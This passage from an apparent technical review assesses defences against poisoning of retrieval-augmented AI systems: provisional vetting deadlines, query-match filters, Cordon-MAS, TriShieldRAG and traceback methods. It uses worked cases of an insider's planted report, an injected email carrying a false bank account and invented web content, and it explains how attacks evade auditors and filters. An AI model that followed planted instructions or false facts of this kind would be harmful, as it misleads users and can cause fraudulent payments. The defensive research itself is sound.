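1. After a quick initial check, the system marks the item "provisional" and gives it a time limit, T. The limit can be shorter for riskier items.
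2. A provisional item competes with trusted ones for the same places in the top-k, with no penalty. The protocol has no access lists of its own, so anyone who asks a matching question can retrieve it unless the company adds permission trimming.
3. If a verifier approves both the source and the content in time, the item becomes "trusted". The content check is compulsory because an insider may have valid credentials.
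4. If time runs out first, the item becomes "hidden". A later approval makes it trusted, but it can never be provisional again.
5. If somebody later discovers a problem with a trusted item, the system marks it "revoked" and stops retrieving it.

The time for which an unvetted item stays searchable, E, then satisfies

E ≤ T + δ,

where δ is the delay between the deadline and the moment when searches stop returning the item. To keep this promise, the program that enforces deadlines must not wait for the verifier. In a simulation with a heavy backlog, items stayed visible for about 50 times the limit when both shared a queue, and for about the limit when they did not. The delay δ can matter too. When the database itself had to apply the change, it took up to about 0.43 seconds in 95% of cases, which would stretch a one-second limit by more than 40%.

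The main test used 600 newsgroup posts and planted passages that repeated the target question. Its verifier was always right but sometimes slow. With the verifier badly backlogged, these are the typical numbers of times that a search returned a planted passage:

| Policy | Planted passages returned |
|---|---|
| No vetting | 49 |
| Searchable while waiting, no deadline | 34 |
| Searchable while waiting, with a deadline | 7 |
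| Vetting before anything is searchable | 0 |

When the verifier kept up, the count was 3 with or without the deadline. The figure of 7 also depends on the chosen limit. A limit of 0.15 seconds gave 1, and a limit of 2 seconds gave 14.

Clean documents gained little in return. With the backlog, vetting first kept a clean item out of the index for 6.3 seconds, while the provisional system made it searchable within 3 milliseconds. But all the clean items then reached the deadline and dropped out of search. Most came back after a gap of typically 5.3 seconds, about when vetting first would have made them searchable anyway. The early access lasted about one second, as long as it had for the planted passages. In general, a provisional period gives clean and planted documents the same amount of early access.

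If a person does the vetting and takes a day, a one-hour limit would make Alice's report searchable for an hour and then hide it for 23. Bob might be able to retrieve her figure in the morning but not at lunchtime. The compromise therefore suits news feeds or support tickets that get fast automatic checks better than budgets that a manager has to approve.

### What the deadline cannot fix

A deadline does not protect against planted text that the verifier wrongly approves. Xu and colleagues also tried a real detector, which flagged passages that repeated themselves and differed from existing posts. It caught 125 of 128 planted passages written in the style it was tuned for, but only 4 of 64 in another style. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean items, about a fifth. In a replay of its decisions on 300 new items, 38 planted ones became trusted and were still searchable when the test ended.

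With an accurate verifier, the deadline should be very effective against the email sender. Zenity's email has to stay in the inbox until the clerk asks about TechCorp, perhaps weeks later, and a passage that is searchable for only one second will almost certainly not be searchable then. The same applies to a message in a public Slack channel. However, the deadline applies to each item separately, so an attacker who can send a fresh copy every second could keep one searchable all the time. A company would therefore also have to limit how many provisional items each sender can have. Neither case has been tested experimentally, and the study did not generate any answers.

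Eve's report would pass the source check because she is an employee. It would probably pass the detector's content check too, because it is not repetitive and closely resembles a genuine document. It would then stay in the index with a "trusted" label.

### Rejecting text that matches the question too well

Many planted documents include the whole question to rank highly, so a filter could reject documents that match a question suspiciously well. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* tested a filter that calculates how much of the question's vocabulary a document contains, giving rare words more weight, and rejects the document if the share reaches a threshold. Because the filter needs the question, it can only run during the search, so it can keep a document out of the prompt but not out of the index.

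A 95% threshold removed every planted document that contained the full question. This is a weak result, because the researchers matched the rule to the attack, and a document that repeats the question will always score close to 100%. The effects on ordinary searches and on attackers who used only four of the question's terms are more informative. For comparison, clean nDCG without a filter was 0.465 for SciFact and 0.267 for NFCorpus.

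| Threshold | Clean quality: SciFact | Clean quality: NFCorpus | Four-term attack reaches top ten: SciFact | Four-term attack reaches top ten: NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.440 | 0.134 | 78.0% | 22.3% |
| 40% | 0.082 | 0.065 | 5.3% | 0.3% |

The lenient threshold barely reduced search quality on SciFact but halved it on NFCorpus. This is probably because NFCorpus questions are so short that a good answer often contains all their distinctive terms and looks just like a planted document. The strict threshold stopped most of the four-term attacks but ruined both search systems. Reranking the results for variety did not change how often planted documents reached the top ten.

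Office questions are often short too. If a clerk asks for "TechCorp bank details", the genuine supplier record contains all three words, so a filter that rejected Zenity's email for containing them would probably reject the record too. Eve's report shares nearly all its wording with Alice's, so the filter would keep or remove both. A public poster who writes 13 words about a restaurant without knowing the question might not trigger it. None of these cases was tested, but the filter seems useful mainly against attackers who copy long questions word for word.

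### Keeping untrusted text away from the writer

The model that writes the answer normally reads every retrieved passage in full. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, argue that this is the underlying weakness, because a model can flag evidence as suspicious and still use it. When they told a model to look for contradictions between documents and ignore dubious documents, the attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%, even though the model's reasoning had often identified the contradictions. Fan and colleagues found a similar gap between flagging suspicious evidence and ignoring it in scope-transfer poisoning.

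Cordon-MAS uses information-flow control, which restricts where untrusted text can travel. It divides the work among four components, most of them calls to a language model:

1. The extractor is the only one that reads the retrieved documents. It turns each factual statement into a card with a few fields, such as "Lisbon office", "approved budget", the amount and the source.
2. The auditor compares the cards without seeing the documents. It rejects a claim that has a strong effect on the answer but little support from other sources.
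3. The gate reads the remaining cards and decides whether they answer the question, conflict, or are insufficient.
4. The synthesizer writes the answer using only the cards that the gate has approved.

The auditor gives each claim a risk score

R = I × (1 − S),

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims from other documents on the same subject that agree with it. It rejects any claim with R above 0.65. Suppose Bob's search returns Eve's file, Alice's report and the budget note, and I is 0.9 for every claim. Nobody agrees with Eve, so her claim scores 0.9 and is rejected. One of the two other claims agrees with Alice's, which gives her 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and it passes.

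If the search returns only Eve's file and Alice's report, neither has any support. Both score 0.9, the auditor rejects both, and Bob gets no answer. This protects him from Eve's figure, but Eve has still stopped him from getting the real one.

### Results and costs of Cordon-MAS

On five question sets, Confundo-style attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time without a defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, so answers that mentioned the claim only to reject it did not count.

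The system declined to answer 40% of ordinary questions when no attack was under way. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system. Most of the refusals therefore replaced wrong answers, at least on these benchmarks, where the undefended system got 47% of questions wrong. The defended system answered only 40% of questions that need facts from two articles, because the extractor reads each document separately. It also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

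The 2.1% figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from 50 questions per set, and a repeat on SciFact with a different random sample gave 26.5% instead of 2%. Attacks that planted several mutually supporting documents got past the auditor 70% of the time and through the whole system 63% of the time. When five planted documents per question used CorruptRAG's "out of date" framing, attacks on SciFact succeeded 26% of the time, even with an extra check against the model's own knowledge.

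Yu and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing, but their tests suggest the auditor contributes more. When they removed the auditor and kept the rest, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 41%, which is higher than the undefended system's average in the main experiment. The two experiments differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that separation alone protects an answer from false facts, which a card can hold as easily as true ones.

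Separation should help more against commands. Eve's instruction to ignore other documents and the instructions in Zenity's email are not factual statements, so they have no obvious place on a card. Both attackers would lose the text that made the model ignore genuine sources, unless the extractor followed it first. This is an inference, because the experiments tested false claims and did not use either attack.

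The payments clerk would then probably get a refusal, because the false account number and the genuine one contradict each other and each has only one source. If the supplier were new and had no details on file, the false number would be the only one, and it would also fail the audit. In either case the right outcome follows, which is that she has to phone TechCorp.

The formula offers less protection against a member of the public who posts content. Removing Sol Azteca from a list of ten restaurants hardly changes the answer, so the value of I might be 0.1. R would be at most 0.1 even with no support from any other page, and the invented restaurant would pass. This happens because the auditor is meant to catch claims that decide the whole answer, and a product can be promoted just by appearing on the list.

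### When planted documents are the majority

Combining several checks still leaves a system dependent on other sources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) places one check where documents enter the index, one at retrieval and one when the model writes its answer. Together they cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% against an attacker who did not try to evade them. The second and third checks recover the correct answer only while planted documents are a minority of the top-k results.

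Narrow permissions make such a majority easier to reach. Dan can read only one genuine document on the budget, so two planted files would outnumber it. None of these studies tested readers with different permissions, but a defence based on agreement should be weakest for people with the narrowest access.

### Finding the planted passage afterwards

Some planted text will get past vetting, and somebody may then notice a false answer. RAGForensics, an earlier traceback method, uses a language model to identify which of the retrieved texts are responsible for that answer. Even with the right document, an investigator may still have to find the planted passage in a long report that is mostly true.

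*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a way to find the exact words that caused a false answer. The system records each question, the passages that went into the prompt, and the answer. When someone flags an answer, the system picks out suspicious stretches of text in those passages and reruns the prompt with one of them masked. If the false answer disappears, that stretch probably caused it. Cui and Liu tested this on five kinds of attack and six models, and report that it balanced finding planted words against wrongly flagging harmless ones better than the methods they compared it with.

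In Bob's case, the record would contain the text of Eve's file even if she had suppressed the citation or had since deleted the file. Masking her instruction would make Copilot show both versions of the sales figures again, which would identify that instruction as the text that had suppressed Alice's version. The record would contain confidential passages, so it would need access lists as strict as those on the original documents.

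Masking works less well when the prompt contains several copies of the false figure. If both Eve's file and Bob's plan are in the prompt, hiding only one may leave the answer unchanged, so neither will appear to be the source. An investigator would have to mask both at once.

Traceback can work against all three attackers, but only after the first false answer and only if somebody doubts it. The payments clerk may suspect nothing for weeks, so the company would need to keep the records at least that long. If the source is a Reddit comment, the company can't delete it but can stop its own agent from using the page.

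*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for detecting planted text before the model answers. TRACE measures which words in each retrieved document would most influence the model, and raises an alarm if the same words recur in several documents. At a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of five-document PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. When at least three genuine documents supported the same answer, false alarms rose to 39%, although that test used only 17 questions. TRACE thus tends to flag the agreement among honest sources that other defences rely on. It would probably miss Eve's report and Zenity's email, because each attack used only one document.

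Once the company has found the planted text, it has to decide how much else to remove. Xu and colleagues label each chunk with its document, source and upload batch, so that an administrator can revoke any of these at once. In their test, revoking at any of the three levels removed every planted item. Revoking the whole source also removed about 83% of the clean items, revoking the batch removed about 43%, and revoking only the affected documents removed none. Revoking only the affected documents is safe only if the investigator has found them all. If an attacker has taken over a colleague's account, the company may have to revoke everything uploaded from it since the takeover and check it again. An administrator couldn't use any of these labels to find Bob's plan, because he saved it as a document of his own.
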